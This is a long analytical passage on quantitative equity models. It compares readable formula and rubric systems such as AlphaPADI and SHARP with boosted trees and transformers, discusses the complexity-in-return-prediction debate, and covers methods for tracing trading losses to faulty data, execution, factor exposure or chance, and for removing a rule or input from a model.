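The uncertainty is also larger than the paper's significance tests suggest. Those tests compare five runs of each program, so they measure random variation between searches but don't account for how much the results depend on the years tested, 2023–2025. That period contains only about 36 non-overlapping 20-day returns. For the CSI300, AlphaPADI's daily ICs have a standard deviation of about 0.145, so the standard error of their average is roughly 0.145 / √36 = 0.024. The average IC of 0.044 is therefore only 1.8 standard errors above zero.

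Much of the return came from a rising market, since the test portfolios only bought stocks. On the CSI500, AlphaPADI earned 14.4% a year, two percentage points more than the index, and all three Alpha158 models earned less than the index.

The paper's Sharpe ratios are hard to believe, so the ICs are a safer basis for comparison. AlphaPADI's ratio of 2.86 on the CSI300, with a return of 10.6%, implies a volatility of 3.7% a year, much lower than a stock portfolio normally has. For AlphaAgent, one of the rival formula programs, the figures imply a volatility of 5.1%, even though its drawdown was 39.5%.

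Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Expert Factors*, found a larger gap when they tested predictions of five-day returns over a different period, 2021–2023. Their formulas, also combined linearly, had an IC of 0.057 on the CSI300 and 0.072 on the CSI500. XGBoost had 0.019 and 0.017, and a neural network had 0.012 and 0.016. Both black-box models again used standard settings. They report no returns or trading costs, so it isn't clear how much of the advantage a firm could have kept.

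Another formula program, AlphaGen, appears in both papers. Its IC on the CSI300 was 0.050 in the earlier test and 0.029 in the later one, while XGBoost's was 0.019 in both. AlphaGen's IC was thus 2.6 times XGBoost's in the earlier test and 1.5 times in the later one, which used different dates, a different horizon and a different test design.

Zhao and colleagues also found that several formula programs reached similar results. They suspect there is a limit to what anyone can extract from the six inputs they used: four daily prices, trading volume and an average price. If so, these comparisons are little help in judging a boosted-tree model with 200 inputs, including company accounts or analysts' forecasts.

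Formulas are not always easy to read. AlphaPADI allows up to 20 symbols per formula, so a reviewer might have to read 50 formulas containing as many as 1,000 symbols in total.

### Order-book forecasts

These results do not carry over to order books. AlphaPADI scores each stock once a day and holds it for 20 days, and five years of daily data on 300 stocks amount to about 365,000 observations. The small transformer described earlier makes about half a million forecasts for Apple shares in a single day. Many observations overlap in both cases, but a complex model has much more to learn from in an order book, so it has a better chance of finding patterns that a short rule would miss.

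Naviglio and Lillo's short formula roughly matched their neural network, which is some evidence against a large advantage even here. But the network used only recent trades and price changes, not the full stream of orders and cancellations.

Accuracy is also a poor guide to profit at this speed. Suppose a model correctly predicts that the mid-price will rise by half a cent when the gap between the best bid and offer is one cent. A trader who buys at the offer and later sells at the bid still loses half a cent. A fair comparison of rules with an order-book transformer would therefore need to include the cost of trading on each forecast.

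### SHARP's returns

Chen and colleagues tested SHARP on three sectors of 16 stocks each. They optimised the rubric on four months of data, used a fifth month to decide which changes to accept, and tested the result on the next two months. Three rounds of this gave 122 test days between 2025 and 2026. The returns below are totals for those days, after a cost of 0.05% per trade.

| System | Technology | Biotech | Consumer | Average |
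|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHARP with GPT-4o-mini | +33.2% | +12.7% | +16.8% | +20.9% |
| SHARP with GPT-4.1-mini | +22.9% | +17.8% | −0.5% | +13.4% |
| FinCon with GPT-4o-mini | +14.8% | +18.8% | +14.0% | +15.9% |
| Random portfolios | −8.4% | −7.8% | −7.7% | −8.0% |

FinCon, the closest rival, is a group of language-model agents that record what they learn as investment beliefs in ordinary prose. The random portfolios lost money because heavy trading incurred repeated costs.

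With GPT-4o-mini, SHARP's starting rules returned only 0.6% on average before optimisation. They were generic financial rules of thumb that a reviewer could easily have found sensible, but being readable and plausible did not make them profitable. Most of the return came from later revisions.

The results also depend on the language model. SHARP averaged about 9% with Qwen2.5-72B and about 8% with Llama-3.3-70B, two models that a firm can run on its own computers. In technology stocks, SHARP's largest drawdown was 7.3% with GPT-4o-mini but 27.3% with GPT-4.1-mini. A risk manager who approved the approach based on one language model could see much larger losses with another.

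SHARP's best Sharpe ratio was 2.45, for technology stocks. If daily returns are independent, the standard error of an annualised Sharpe ratio is approximately

$$\text{SE} \approx \sqrt{\frac{252}{\text{number of days}}} = \sqrt{\frac{252}{122}} \approx 1.44,$$

where 252 is the number of trading days in a year. The best result is therefore about 1.7 standard errors from zero, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.4 to 5.3. This makes no allowance for having picked the best of several results.

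Averaging across the sectors strengthens the evidence somewhat. The average Sharpe ratio is 1.83, which is 2.2 standard errors from zero if the three portfolios' returns are independent but only 1.3 if they are perfectly correlated. Chen and colleagues describe the results as directional evidence, not a formal claim about long-term returns.

SHARP's lead over FinCon is weaker still. It comes entirely from technology stocks, and FinCon did better on average in the other two sectors. SHARP's average Sharpe ratio was 1.83 and FinCon's was 1.59, a difference of about 0.23 before rounding. If the two systems' returns had a correlation of 0.5, a difference of that size would take about 70 years of data to reach two standard errors.

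SHARP's returns would probably be lower in real trading. The backtest assumes that every order executes at the official opening price and that SHARP's trades don't move the market. Costs of 0.05% per trade reduced the random portfolios' returns by about eight percentage points over 122 days. If SHARP trades as much as those portfolios did, another 0.05% per trade would reduce its return by about eight more points.

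Chen and colleagues did not compare SHARP with boosted trees or an order-book transformer, the two kinds of model they criticise as hard to oversee. The experiments therefore can't show what a firm would gain or lose by replacing either with SHARP.

### The dispute over complexity

Financial economists disagree about whether very complex models predict returns better than simple ones. In *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2024) argued that complex models do. They proved, under their assumptions, that simple models severely understate how predictable returns are compared with models that have more parameters than observations, and they reported the same pattern in the US stock market.

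One model takes 15 inputs, such as the market's dividend yield, and turns them into as many as 12,000 "random features", each the sine or cosine of a randomly weighted sum of the inputs. A linear regression on these features, trained on only the previous 12 months, predicts the next month's market return. The model appeared to time the market well, although statisticians would normally expect it to fit the 12 months perfectly and predict badly.

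Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, showed that this model is much simpler than it looks. When a regression has more features than observations and no penalty on large coefficients, its forecast is a weighted average of the returns it was trained on:

$$\hat r_{t+1} = w_1 r_t + w_2 r_{t-1} + \dots + w_{12}\, r_{t-11}.$$

The weights depend on how closely each past month's inputs resemble the current ones. With thousands of random features, the similarity of two months is approximately exp(−2*d*²), where *d* is the distance between their inputs. Similarity is 0.61 at a distance of 0.5 and 0.14 at a distance of 1. Inputs such as the dividend yield change slowly, so the most recent months are usually the most similar and get the largest weights. The forecast is therefore high when the market has recently risen, so the model follows a momentum strategy. When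 the inputs are volatile, all past months are less similar to the current one and the model takes smaller positions.

Nagel tested whether the model had learned that momentum works by altering the returns so that gains tended to reverse. The model still gave positive weights to recent returns, and its risk-adjusted return was negative. In another test, he removed most of the predictive information from the inputs but kept their persistence and changing volatility, and performance barely changed. These tests are convincing evidence that the model's success did not come from learning how its inputs predict returns when it was trained on 12 months of data.

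Nagel also proposed a simple substitute formula that gives steadily declining weights to the last 12 monthly returns and scales the result down when the inputs are volatile. It performed about as well as the complex model and explained most of that model's abnormal returns. A firm that replaced the 12,000 features with this formula would have lost little performance, and a risk manager could have seen immediately that the firm was betting on momentum.

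In *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that the complex models in their tests failed to beat an even simpler benchmark, a forecast equal to the average past return. They also object to measuring complexity by counting parameters. A regression with 1,000 features and a huge penalty on its coefficients behaves as if it had one parameter, while a regression with 15 inputs and no penalty has 16.

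Malamud and Kelly (2025) reply to earlier critics in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, writing that the challenges have "little bearing" on the original theory or findings and distinguishing a model's nominal complexity from its effective complexity. One of those critics, Buncic (2025), found that the benefit of complexity disappears if one averages the forecasts from many random draws of features before measuring performance. Nagel reports that Kelly and Malamud answer that an average of many simple models is itself a complex model. That is a fair point about Buncic's test, but it doesn't explain why the model followed momentum when returns reversed.

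*Is sophistication a panacea?* (Laguerre, 2026) compares complex random-feature models with a forecast of zero. It suggests that the complex models can beat that forecast only if their penalty on large coefficients is big enough, and that a weaker signal requires a bigger penalty. If the relationship between inputs and returns changes after training, the models need a stronger signal to beat it at all. With the penalty set this way, portfolios based on the complex model did substantially better than a strategy of betting against recent price moves. *Overparametrized models with posterior drift* (2025) finds that the gains in Kelly and colleagues' results run out at about 50 features per observation, which for 12 months of data means 600 features rather than 12,000.

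A model with too little data can fail to forecast returns even when they are predictable. *Limits To (Machine) Learning* (2025) therefore tries to estimate a lower bound on how predictable returns really are.

Most of this dispute concerns timing a single market index, whereas an alpha model ranks many stocks and so has more data for each month. Didisheim, Ke and colleagues report in *Complexity in Factor Pricing Models* that models with extremely large numbers of factors beat simpler ones by a wide margin across individual stocks. Nagel thinks his criticism applies there at least in part, but accepts that data on many stocks may let a model learn from a shorter history. The case against complexity is therefore much stronger for market timing than for stock selection.

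### Rudin's argument and noisy data

Rudin also argues that simple and complex models often perform about equally well when the inputs are structured and meaningful, so firms don't usually have to choose between accuracy and interpretability. If many models fit the data about equally well, at least one is likely to be interpretable. Developers can also find mistakes more easily in an interpretable model and use what they learn to improve it.

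Noise strengthens part of Rudin's argument. Models of returns rarely explain more than 5% of the variation, as Laguerre notes, so many models will look about equally good on any realistic amount of data. The three models using the Alpha158 inputs are an example. The argument also requires structured, meaningful inputs, which typical boosted-tree models have but models trained on raw order-book events do not.

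Models that look equal in noisy data may not be equal. Suppose a black box has a true Sharpe ratio 0.5 higher than a set of rules, and both run at a volatility of 10% a year. The difference is worth 5% a year, or $50 million on a $1 billion portfolio. If their returns have a correlation of 0.5, a firm would need about 16 years of data for the difference to reach two standard errors. The firm could therefore find no significant difference between the models and still give up a lot of money by choosing the rules.

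Noise also makes it easier to choose a bad readable model. AlphaPADI evaluates up to 40,000 formulas in a search, and Yu and colleagues warn that the best-scoring formulas in such searches tend to have inflated scores. A final test on unseen data corrects for this until researchers start choosing methods by their results on the same test years.

### When the cost is small, large or unknown

A firm that ranks stocks from daily prices and volumes appears to give up little return by choosing readable rules, especially if it holds the stocks for weeks. In that setting, linear combinations of readable inputs performed well against standard black-box models. A firm also gives up little if analysis shows that a complex model mostly follows a pattern someone can write down, as Nagel found with momentum.

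The loss in returns from using readable rules could be large for a firm that trades on raw order-book data, where there are enough examples to train a complex model and the useful patterns may involve dozens of events. It could also be large if the firm writes sensible rules by hand and never tests or revises them, as SHARP's starting rules suggest.

It is unknown how much return a firm would lose by using readable rules instead of a carefully tuned boosted-tree model with 200 varied inputs, and published averages would be a poor guide to any particular firm's model. The firm can run its black box and a rule-based version side by side on the same stocks, with the same trading costs, and study the daily difference in their returns. This works best if the two models usually agree. If their returns have a correlation of 0.9, a Sharpe ratio difference of 0.5 would take about three years to reach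 two standard errors, instead of 16.

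## Tracing a loss to its cause

When a trading model loses money, the cause could lie anywhere between the data feed and the exchange, or there may be no cause that anyone can fix. It makes sense to check the possibilities in a fixed order: a fault in the data or code, the cost of execution, an exposure shared with the rest of the market, a signal that has stopped working, and finally chance. The early checks take little effort and can give a definite answer. The later checks also depend on them, because nobody can judge whether a signal still works if the program has been reading it in the wrong units.

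The table shows what evidence would point to each cause and whether staff can find it without examining how the model turns inputs into scores.

| Possible cause | Evidence for it | Can staff settle it without opening the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Data or code fault | An independent calculation from the raw data gives different scores, risks or positions | Usually |
| Execution cost | The same positions would have earned more at the prices a backtest assumes | Yes |
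| Common market exposure | Known factors account for the loss, and similar funds lost money on the same days | Mostly |
| Failing signal | The signal has stopped predicting returns over a long period | Only for the total score; finding the signal requires its separate contribution |
| Chance | The loss is within the normal range for a working model | Yes, but only as a probability |

### Faults in data and code

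AXA Rosenberg, a quantitative fund manager, used an optimiser to balance the output of a risk model against that of an alpha model, which scored companies on earnings and valuation. In April 2007 two programmers connected a new risk model to the optimiser. Some risk figures were decimals and others were percentages, and the code did not convert them all to the same unit. Reading 0.05 as 0.05% instead of 5%, for example, understates a risk a hundredfold. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Barr M. Rosenberg* (2011), the error effectively removed a key control on risks that many stocks share, such as exposure to a single industry. It affected more than 600 client portfolios and caused losses of about $217 million.

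The error went unnoticed for two years, until an employee compared the risk model with its planned replacement and got unexpected results. The SEC found that Barr Rosenberg, the firm's co-founder, told staff to keep quiet about it. He settled without admitting or denying the findings. Clients were already complaining about poor returns and too much exposure to certain industries, and the firm told them that market volatility was to blame. Volatility nearly always explains part of a loss, so it is easy to accept as the cause, which is a good reason to rule out a code fault first.

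A readable alpha model would not have exposed this error, because the alpha model was working. Someone could have found it by independently calculating the portfolios' industry exposures and comparing them with what the optimiser was supposed to allow.

Faults can also make money. Global Trading's *Two Sigma fined US$90m by SEC over trading model scandal* reports that the employee who made unauthorised changes at Two Sigma altered the "decorrelation" parameters of 14 live models. These parameters are meant to keep a model's forecasts from duplicating those of other models. The changes cost some clients about $165 million but gave others more than $400 million in unintended gains, according to the law firm Carlton Fields. A firm that investigates only losses could miss the changes that produced gains. Comparing the parameters in use with the approved copy would reveal both kinds, and doesn't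 require anyone to understand the model. In June 2022 another Two Sigma employee accidentally overwrote several models' parameters, and the firm reversed the changes before the market opened.

### Execution costs and late signals

A firm measures execution cost by calculating what the model's chosen positions would have returned at the backtest's prices, then subtracting its actual return. Suppose SHARP's positions would have gained 0.3% over a month at official opening prices, but the firm lost 0.9%. Execution accounts for the 1.2-percentage-point difference, and the forecasts were profitable before execution costs.

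Chen and colleagues expect a gap of this kind. A live system would usually spread its orders over a short period after the open, so its prices would differ from the official one, especially for smaller companies and on days with volatile news. If the language model finished its analysis late, the portfolio would have no signal that morning.

A correct forecast can also come too late to trade on. SHARP buys at the next day's open, so it misses any overnight rise. Chen and colleagues cite research in which prices absorb text-based news within one to four days. An investigator can measure the returns that followed SHARP's scores, first from the close and then from the next open. If the scores predict returns from the close but not from the open, the signal works but the firm is trading on it too late, and rewriting the rules for interpreting news would not help.

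### Losses shared with other funds

A portfolio can hold equal amounts of bought and shorted stocks and still make a large bet on a common factor, such as momentum. Risk managers estimate these bets by regressing the portfolio's daily return on the returns of known factors:

$$r_t = a + b_1 f_{1,t} + \dots + b_k f_{k,t} + e_t,$$

where each *f* is a factor's return, each *b* is the portfolio's exposure to it, *a* is the average return that the factors do not explain, and *e* is the rest of that day's return. In July 2026 the momentum factor fell 10.3%, as Institutional Investor reported. A portfolio with a momentum exposure of 0.2 would have lost about 2.1% from that alone.

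Similar funds' results are also useful evidence. Goldman Sachs data in *Hedge Fund Stock Pickers Lost 2.9% in a Week* (2026) show that stock-picking, systematic and multi-strategy funds all fell by more than 0.8% on the same day three times in 2026. This had not happened between the start of the Covid pandemic and the end of 2025. Institutional Investor's *Even Market-Neutral Funds Couldn't Escape the AI Slump in October* reports that an index of market-neutral funds, which try to earn returns independent of the market, lost 2.48% in October 2026, its worst October on record. A model that lost 2% that month may not have had a problem of its own.

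MSCI's *Unraveling Summer 2025's Quant Fund Wobble* (2025) shows how much an outsider can learn about a loss without seeing any fund's holdings. Goldman Sachs estimated that quantitative stock funds lost 4.2% in June and July 2025, while the US market rose about 8%. The losses came steadily, which suggested a market-wide trend rather than a rally in a few stocks. Heavily shorted and volatile stocks did well, while profitable companies and stocks with strong momentum did badly. Many such funds bet on the opposite.

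MSCI also found that stocks that were both heavily shorted and volatile rose more than the two factors' separate effects added together would predict. An ordinary regression would leave the extra loss in the unexplained part of the return, where a risk manager could mistake it for a failing signal. MSCI, which sells factor models, calls its account "plausible", which is fair because it could not check the funds' positions.

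Finding a common exposure explains the loss but does not justify the exposure, so the risk manager still has to ask whether anyone intended to bet that much on momentum. A readable rule can help. If SHARP's rubric favours stocks that have recently risen, as one version did, reading the rubric shows the reason for the exposure.

### A failing signal or bad luck

If none of these checks accounts for the loss, either the model has deteriorated or the loss was bad luck. SHARP's large drawdown in technology stocks with GPT-4.1-mini came mostly in the second half of the test period. Chen and colleagues attribute this to signal decay as the market moved further from the training period. But they trained a new rubric for each two-month test window, so the last test months were as close to their training data as the first. With GPT-4o-mini, the drawdown on the same stocks and dates was only about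 a quarter as large. Chance or the change of language model could explain these results at least as well as decay.

A model can also lose money when none of its signals has decayed. *Why Has Factor Investing Failed?* (Lopez de Prado and Zoonekynd, 2024) proves that a badly specified factor model can produce systematic losses even if the reward for each factor stays constant and the model has the signs right. The fault then is in how the developers specified the model, so replacing the worst-looking signal might not fix it.

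Noise makes all of this hard to establish. Suppose a portfolio has a daily volatility of 1%, and a bad rule costs it 0.10% on each day the rule fires. After 30 such days the rule has cost 3%, which any portfolio manager would care about. The usual test divides the average daily effect by its standard error:

$$t = \frac{0.10\%}{1\%/\sqrt{30}} \approx 0.55.$$

By convention, a t-statistic of about 2 counts as persuasive evidence. Reaching 2 takes (2 × 1 / 0.10)² = 400 days on which the rule fires. If it fires one day in four, the firm would need more than six years of data. SHARP's technology portfolio had a daily volatility of roughly 1.6%, estimated from its return and Sharpe ratio, which raises the requirement to about 1,000 such days.

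An investigator can use far fewer days of data by running the model with and without the rule on the same days and studying the difference. Suppose removing the rule replaces one of the five stocks bought with another. If both stocks have a daily volatility of 2% and their returns have a correlation of 0.5, the returns of the two portfolios differ by about 0.4% a day. Market moves that affect both versions cancel out, so 64 days are enough instead of 400. This isolates the rule's effect when a program applies the rules exactly. In SHARP, deleting a rule may also change other stocks' scores, which makes its effect harder to isolate.

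Testing many rules to find the one that caused a loss further weakens the evidence against any one of them. If 18 rules are all harmless and independent, there is still about a 34% chance that at least one looks harmful, with a *t*-statistic of −2 or lower. Among 200 harmless inputs, four or five would look harmful on average.

Whole signals are no easier to judge. If the average IC of Jin and colleagues' formulas for large Chinese stocks dropped from 0.044 to zero, it would take about 43 separate 20-day periods, or more than three years, for the drop to reach two standard errors. The CFA Institute (2025) reports that an index of classic stock factors has had a Sharpe ratio of 0.17 since 2007, with a *t* of 0.69, which is too low to establish, even after eighteen years, whether those factors earn anything.

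### How SHARP traces losses to rules

Chen and colleagues automate the search for bad rules. They start from the way a good researcher responds to a losing trade, which is to find the faulty rule, adjust it and leave the rest of the strategy alone. SHARP does this in a loop:

1. It backtests the current rubric on four months of training data.
2. It selects the 20 days with the worst portfolio returns.
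3. A language model called the attribution agent receives each day's holdings, predictions, reported rules, actual returns and headlines. It looks for recurring errors, and SHARP keeps those found on at least three of the 20 days.
4. An evolution agent proposes up to three edits, each of which changes, adds or removes a rule.
5. SHARP backtests the edited rubric on a separate validation month. It accepts the edits if the excess return is no more than 0.5 percentage points below the best so far, and otherwise discards them.

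After five rounds, SHARP keeps the rubric that did best in the validation month and freezes it for trading.

The validation step guards against edits that only suit the training data, but one month is a short test. If daily volatility is 1% and the old and new portfolios' returns have a correlation of 0.9, the difference between their monthly returns has a standard deviation of about two percentage points, four times the tolerance. In the first round, an edit with no real effect would pass about 60% of the time, and one that lowers the expected return by one percentage point a month would pass about 40% of the time. SHARP also accepts or rejects all of a round's edits together, so a bad edit can pass alongside a good one.

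### Checking one of SHARP's diagnoses

Chen and colleagues publish the record of one round, which covers training data from 15 April to 14 August 2025 and includes the Nvidia trade of 16 May. The attribution agent's most common diagnosis, on 17 of the 20 worst days, was that SHARP predicted gains for stocks that had already rallied on the same news. It also diagnosed too much reliance on analysts' upgrades (15 days) and too little discounting of other news near earnings reports (10 days).

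Finding the pattern on 17 of the 20 worst days means little unless we know how often it occurred on other days. The period had 84 trading days, so the "worst" 20 are nearly a quarter of them. The table shows two possibilities for the remaining 64 days.

| | Pattern on 54 of the other 64 days | Pattern on 20 of the other 64 days |
|---|---|---|
| Days with the pattern that were among the worst 20 | 17 of 71 (24%) | 17 of 37 (46%) |
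| Days without the pattern that were among the worst 20 | 3 of 13 (23%) | 3 of 47 (6%) |

The attribution agent has data on only the worst days, so it cannot determine whether the pattern is unrelated to losses, as in the left-hand column, or a strong warning sign, as in the right-hand column.

The pattern may well have been common. A stock with a daily volatility of 2% rises more than 3% in five days about a quarter of the time. If the five stocks bought were independent, at least one would have done so on 76% of days, or about 15 in 20. Stocks in one sector move together, which lowers this figure, but technology stocks were rallying and SHARP buys on good news, both of which raise it. The minimum of three days is an even weaker filter, since a pattern present on 15% of all days has about a 60% chance of appearing on at least three of any 20.

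The diagnosis also doesn't fit the Nvidia trade well. The agent called the `temporal_priced_in` rule's threshold "too loose", but Nvidia's rise was already more than five times that threshold, and the rule was missing from the trade's log. If the language model skipped the rule, the fault was in how the model followed the rubric, and it might skip a stricter rule too. An investigator following the order of diagnosis would have checked this before blaming the rule.

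The evolution agent nevertheless proposed a larger discount for news already reflected in the price, and similar changes to the rules on analysts and earnings. All three edits passed validation. But Chen and colleagues report that the same discount rule turned into a momentum rule.

These accounts need not conflict. The published record covers only the first of five rounds in the earliest of three training windows, and SHARP restarts from the same initial rubric in each window. Chen and colleagues do not say which window or round produced the momentum rule. It could have come from a later round in the same window, which would mean SHARP reversed its earlier correction. It could also have come from another window, but consecutive windows share half their training data, so SHARP would still have reached opposite conclusions from some of the same months.

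The returns of simple strategies give little support to the idea that the momentum rule captured the AI rally of 2025. Over the test period, buying recent winners in the technology group lost 9.5%, which was better than the 18.4% lost by buying recent losers but no better than the 8.4% lost by random portfolios. Momentum may still have been useful in combination with news. But both versions of the rule came with a reason that a portfolio manager could read and accept, even though the two reasons call for opposite trades.

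### What the ablation shows

To find out which parts of the loop matter, Chen and colleagues removed or replaced them one at a time and reran the technology test. This is called an ablation. The results with GPT-4o-mini were:

| Version | Return | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | +33.2% | 2.45 |
| Starting rules, never revised | +7.3% | 0.75 |
| Revision without the attribution agent | +7.1% | 0.73 |
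| Free-form rewriting of the prompt | −12.1% | −0.84 |

Editing the rules without studying the losses did no better than leaving the rules unchanged. The free-form version did worse than no revision. It started from the same rules and kept the attribution agent and the validation step, but it rewrote the instructions as ordinary text instead of editing one rule at a time.

These differences are large, but each Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 1.4. If the versions' returns have a correlation of 0.5, the full system leads the version without attribution by 1.2 standard errors and free-form rewriting by 2.3. The evidence that structured edits beat free-form ones is therefore stronger than the evidence that attribution helps. Neither result shows that the attribution agent's explanations were correct, since an edit can raise returns for a different reason from the one given.

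Chen and colleagues also show how five rounds of free-form rewriting changed the instructions. Their example comes from GPT-4.1-mini, so it illustrates the problem but cannot explain the 12.1% loss with GPT-4o-mini.

| Situation | Original rule | After five rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| The stock has already risen over 3% on the news | Cut the signal by 70% | Cut by at least 70%, or over 90% if the move exceeds 7% |
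| Other news near an earnings report | Cut its weight by 50% | Cut by roughly 70% |
| Upgrade from a top-tier bank | Multiply by 1.3 | Multiply by around 1.5 |
| General market commentary | Cut its weight by 60% | Discount it "heavily" |
| VIX above 25 | Cut bullish estimates by 30% | Cut by about 40% |
| Fewer than three articles | Cap confidence at 0.4 | No such instruction |
| Major corporate event | Double the weight | Double the weight |

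A reviewer could find these changes, shown in the table, by comparing the two texts, but could not find out why they were made. The last limit on confidence when news is scarce disappeared without any record of a decision to remove it. SHARP also changes its thresholds. In biotech, it raised the 3% threshold to 7% and reduced the discount from 70% to 50%. But SHARP stores each change as an edit to a named rule, linked to the losing days that prompted it. An investigator can therefore look up those days and dispute the reason for the change, as with the Nvidia trade.

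### Diagnosing boosted trees over time

A boosted-tree model has no named rules to trace a loss to, so an investigator looks for changes over time in its inputs, its attributions (such as Shapley values) or its errors.

Inputs are easy to monitor, but a change in the data does not show how the model will be affected, as Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*. The same change can come from a broken data feed or from a real change in the world, and only a broken feed needs repair. Their method reproduces both kinds of change on older data with known outcomes and measures how much each one harms the model's performance. A trading firm could test the effect of a broken feed by freezing one price feed for a week in last year's clean data and seeing how the model's positions and returns change.

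Monitoring inputs one at a time can miss a change in how they occur together. In the example tree from the review of black-box models, 40% of stocks had high momentum and low volatility, and only 10% were high on both. Suppose the market changes so that 40% are high on both, 40% are low on both, and 10% fall into each mixed group. Half still have high momentum and half still have high volatility, so separate monitors would detect nothing, but the average prediction falls from 27 basis points to 3. *FMMO* (2026) monitors the inputs jointly for this reason. It also warns that attributions for single predictions can understate an input whose influence is small each time but large across the whole dataset.

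Attribution monitors track which inputs the model relies on. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (2021) describes a commercial tool that ranks inputs by importance in live data and compares that ranking with the one from training. A score of 1 means the rankings are identical, and the tool raises an alert below 0.9. That threshold can be lenient. If three inputs account for 50%, 30% and 20% of importance, swapping the top two gives a score of about 0.91 under the standard formula, which is too high to trigger an alert.

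Retraining complicates the comparison because it can change how closely related inputs rank even when the market has not changed. *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection* (2026) separates the effect of retraining from that of changing data. One version of its audit keeps a model trained on the first three months and explains its predictions in every later month, so any change in the explanations must come from the data. The other version retrains the model each month, so its explanations reflect both effects. A trading firm that retrains monthly could keep an old copy running to separate them in the same way.

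Dividing a model's error among its inputs comes closest to SHARP's attribution of losses. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) does this for a hospital model. When a labelling error affected the input for one room, the model's overall error looked normal, but the part attributed to that input changed visibly. Another input, for the heart condition atrial fibrillation, was useful at first but gradually began to make the predictions worse. The researchers traced this to new technology and staffing, which had changed how long a procedure took. The attribution led them to the right input, but they needed knowledge of the hospital to find the cause.

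The input with the most error is not always the one that has failed. *Explaining the data or explaining a model?* (2020) simulates one input gradually losing its effect on the outcome while another gains influence. Boosted trees trained before the change were wrong about both, but more of the error was attributed to the input that had gained influence, so a portfolio manager who switched off the input with the largest error would have removed the better one.

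*Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (Lyu, Turcan and Wilder, 2025) presents a method for finding a small set of inputs whose relationship to the outcome has changed, and reports that the method needs few new observations. Stock returns are a harder case because they are so noisy. A firm using such a method on a trading model faces the same shortage of data as a firm trying to judge a rule.

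Boosted trees have an advantage over SHARP in diagnosis because an investigator can reproduce their scores exactly instead of relying on a self-reported record. *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (Xue, 2026) reports that, in simulated trading, numerical representations of the agents' plans drifted away from their normal range before drawdowns. This drift could partly substitute for exact reproduction by giving an early warning, but it would not identify a faulty rule.

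SHARP's advantage is that its diagnosis identifies something a person can edit, and the diagnosis can be tested for accuracy. Leest and colleagues tested their method on simulated faults, so they knew the correct answer in advance. A firm could do the same with SHARP by reversing one rule in a copy of the rubric, running the loop and checking whether the attribution agent identifies that rule as the cause. Chen and colleagues report no such test.

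## Overriding one part of a model without retraining

Suppose an investigator has traced a loss to one rule or one input, and the portfolio manager wants it out of the model before the next session. Refitting the model would change parts of it that nobody has complained about. She would rather switch off the faulty part and leave the rest alone. Chen and colleagues argue that readable rules make this possible, whereas boosted trees and transformers make it very hard. For one kind of rule model, the argument follows from simple arithmetic. (Even then, an EU firm may have to retest the edited model.)

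### Deleting a rule from a weighted sum

A model with weighted rules computes

$$s(x) = \sum_k w_k\, c_k(x),$$

where *c*ₖ(*x*) is 1 if stock *x* meets the condition of rule *k* and 0 if it doesn't, and *w*ₖ is the rule's weight. Deleting rule *j* gives

$$s_{-j}(x) = s(x) - w_j\, c_j(x).$$

Removing a rule changes only the scores of the stocks on which it fires, each by exactly the rule's weight. If three rules fire on a stock, with weights of +40, +25 and −15 basis points, the stock scores 50. Without the first rule, it scores 10. The manager can work this out on paper and list in advance every stock whose score will change.

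She can either delete the rule, which treats every stock as if the rule had not fired, or replace it with its average contribution. If the rule fires on 30% of stocks, its average contribution is 12 basis points, and the stock would score 22 rather than the 10 it scores after deletion. Every other stock would also score 12 basis points higher than after deletion, so the ranking would be the same. In a weighted sum, the two methods always differ by the same constant for every stock, so a portfolio that depends only on ranks will hold the same positions under either.

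### Three ways to take momentum out of a tree

The example tree from the review of black-box models scores a stock with high momentum and low volatility at 60 basis points. Because the effect of momentum depends on volatility, the tree contains no momentum term to subtract. The manager has to decide what the model should assume about momentum instead, and she has at least three reasonable options:

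- **Set momentum to low for every stock.** The tree then predicts 10.
- **Average over momentum independently.** Half of all stocks have high momentum, so the prediction is 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 10 = 35.
- **Refit the tree using volatility alone.** Of the stocks with low volatility, 80% have high momentum, so the prediction is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 10 = 50.

Refitting is retraining, included only for comparison. It assumes that the tree's predictions match each group's average return. The table shows how each option affects all four kinds of stock.

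| Momentum, volatility | Original tree | Set to low | Averaged | Refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High, low | 60 | 10 | 35 | 50 |
| High, high | −20 | 10 | −5 | 4 |
| Low, low | 10 | 10 | 35 | 50 |
| Low, high | 10 | 10 | −5 | 4 |

Setting momentum to low gives every stock the same score, so a firm can't use the scores to rank stocks for its portfolio. Averaging and refitting produce the same ranking, but a firm that sizes positions by score would short the volatile stocks after averaging and own small amounts of them after refitting.

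Which column best represents the model without momentum depends on why the manager wants momentum removed. If the data feed has failed but momentum still predicts returns, the refitted tree is the most accurate, because it uses volatility as a substitute for the missing input. If she no longer believes momentum predicts returns, that substitution is a defect. Low-volatility stocks score 50 partly because most of them had high momentum in the training data, so the refitted tree still relies on momentum indirectly.

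Subtracting momentum's Shapley value from 60 doesn't produce any of these answers. It gives 51 if the reviewer used independent averaging and 46.5 if the reviewer used conditional averaging. With independent averaging, the Shapley value of 9 is the mean of two effects, −7 when volatility is unknown and +25 when it is known. The manager knows the stock's volatility, so only the +25 is relevant to her, and she can't recover it from the Shapley value alone.

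Software can average an input out of trained boosted trees without refitting them. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) describes an algorithm that follows both branches wherever a tree splits on the removed input, and weights each branch by its share of the training data. Two trees that make identical predictions can give different results after momentum is removed if they split on their inputs in a different order. The example tree, which splits on momentum first, gives 35. A tree that makes the same predictions but splits on volatility first gives 50, because the weights are then calculated only from stocks with low volatility.

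*Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm* (2025) avoids this by writing a trained ensemble as a sum of terms for single inputs and for combinations of inputs. The sum is unique even if the inputs are correlated. For the example stock, it is

60 = 27 (average) + 5 (momentum) + 20 (volatility) + 8 (the pair).

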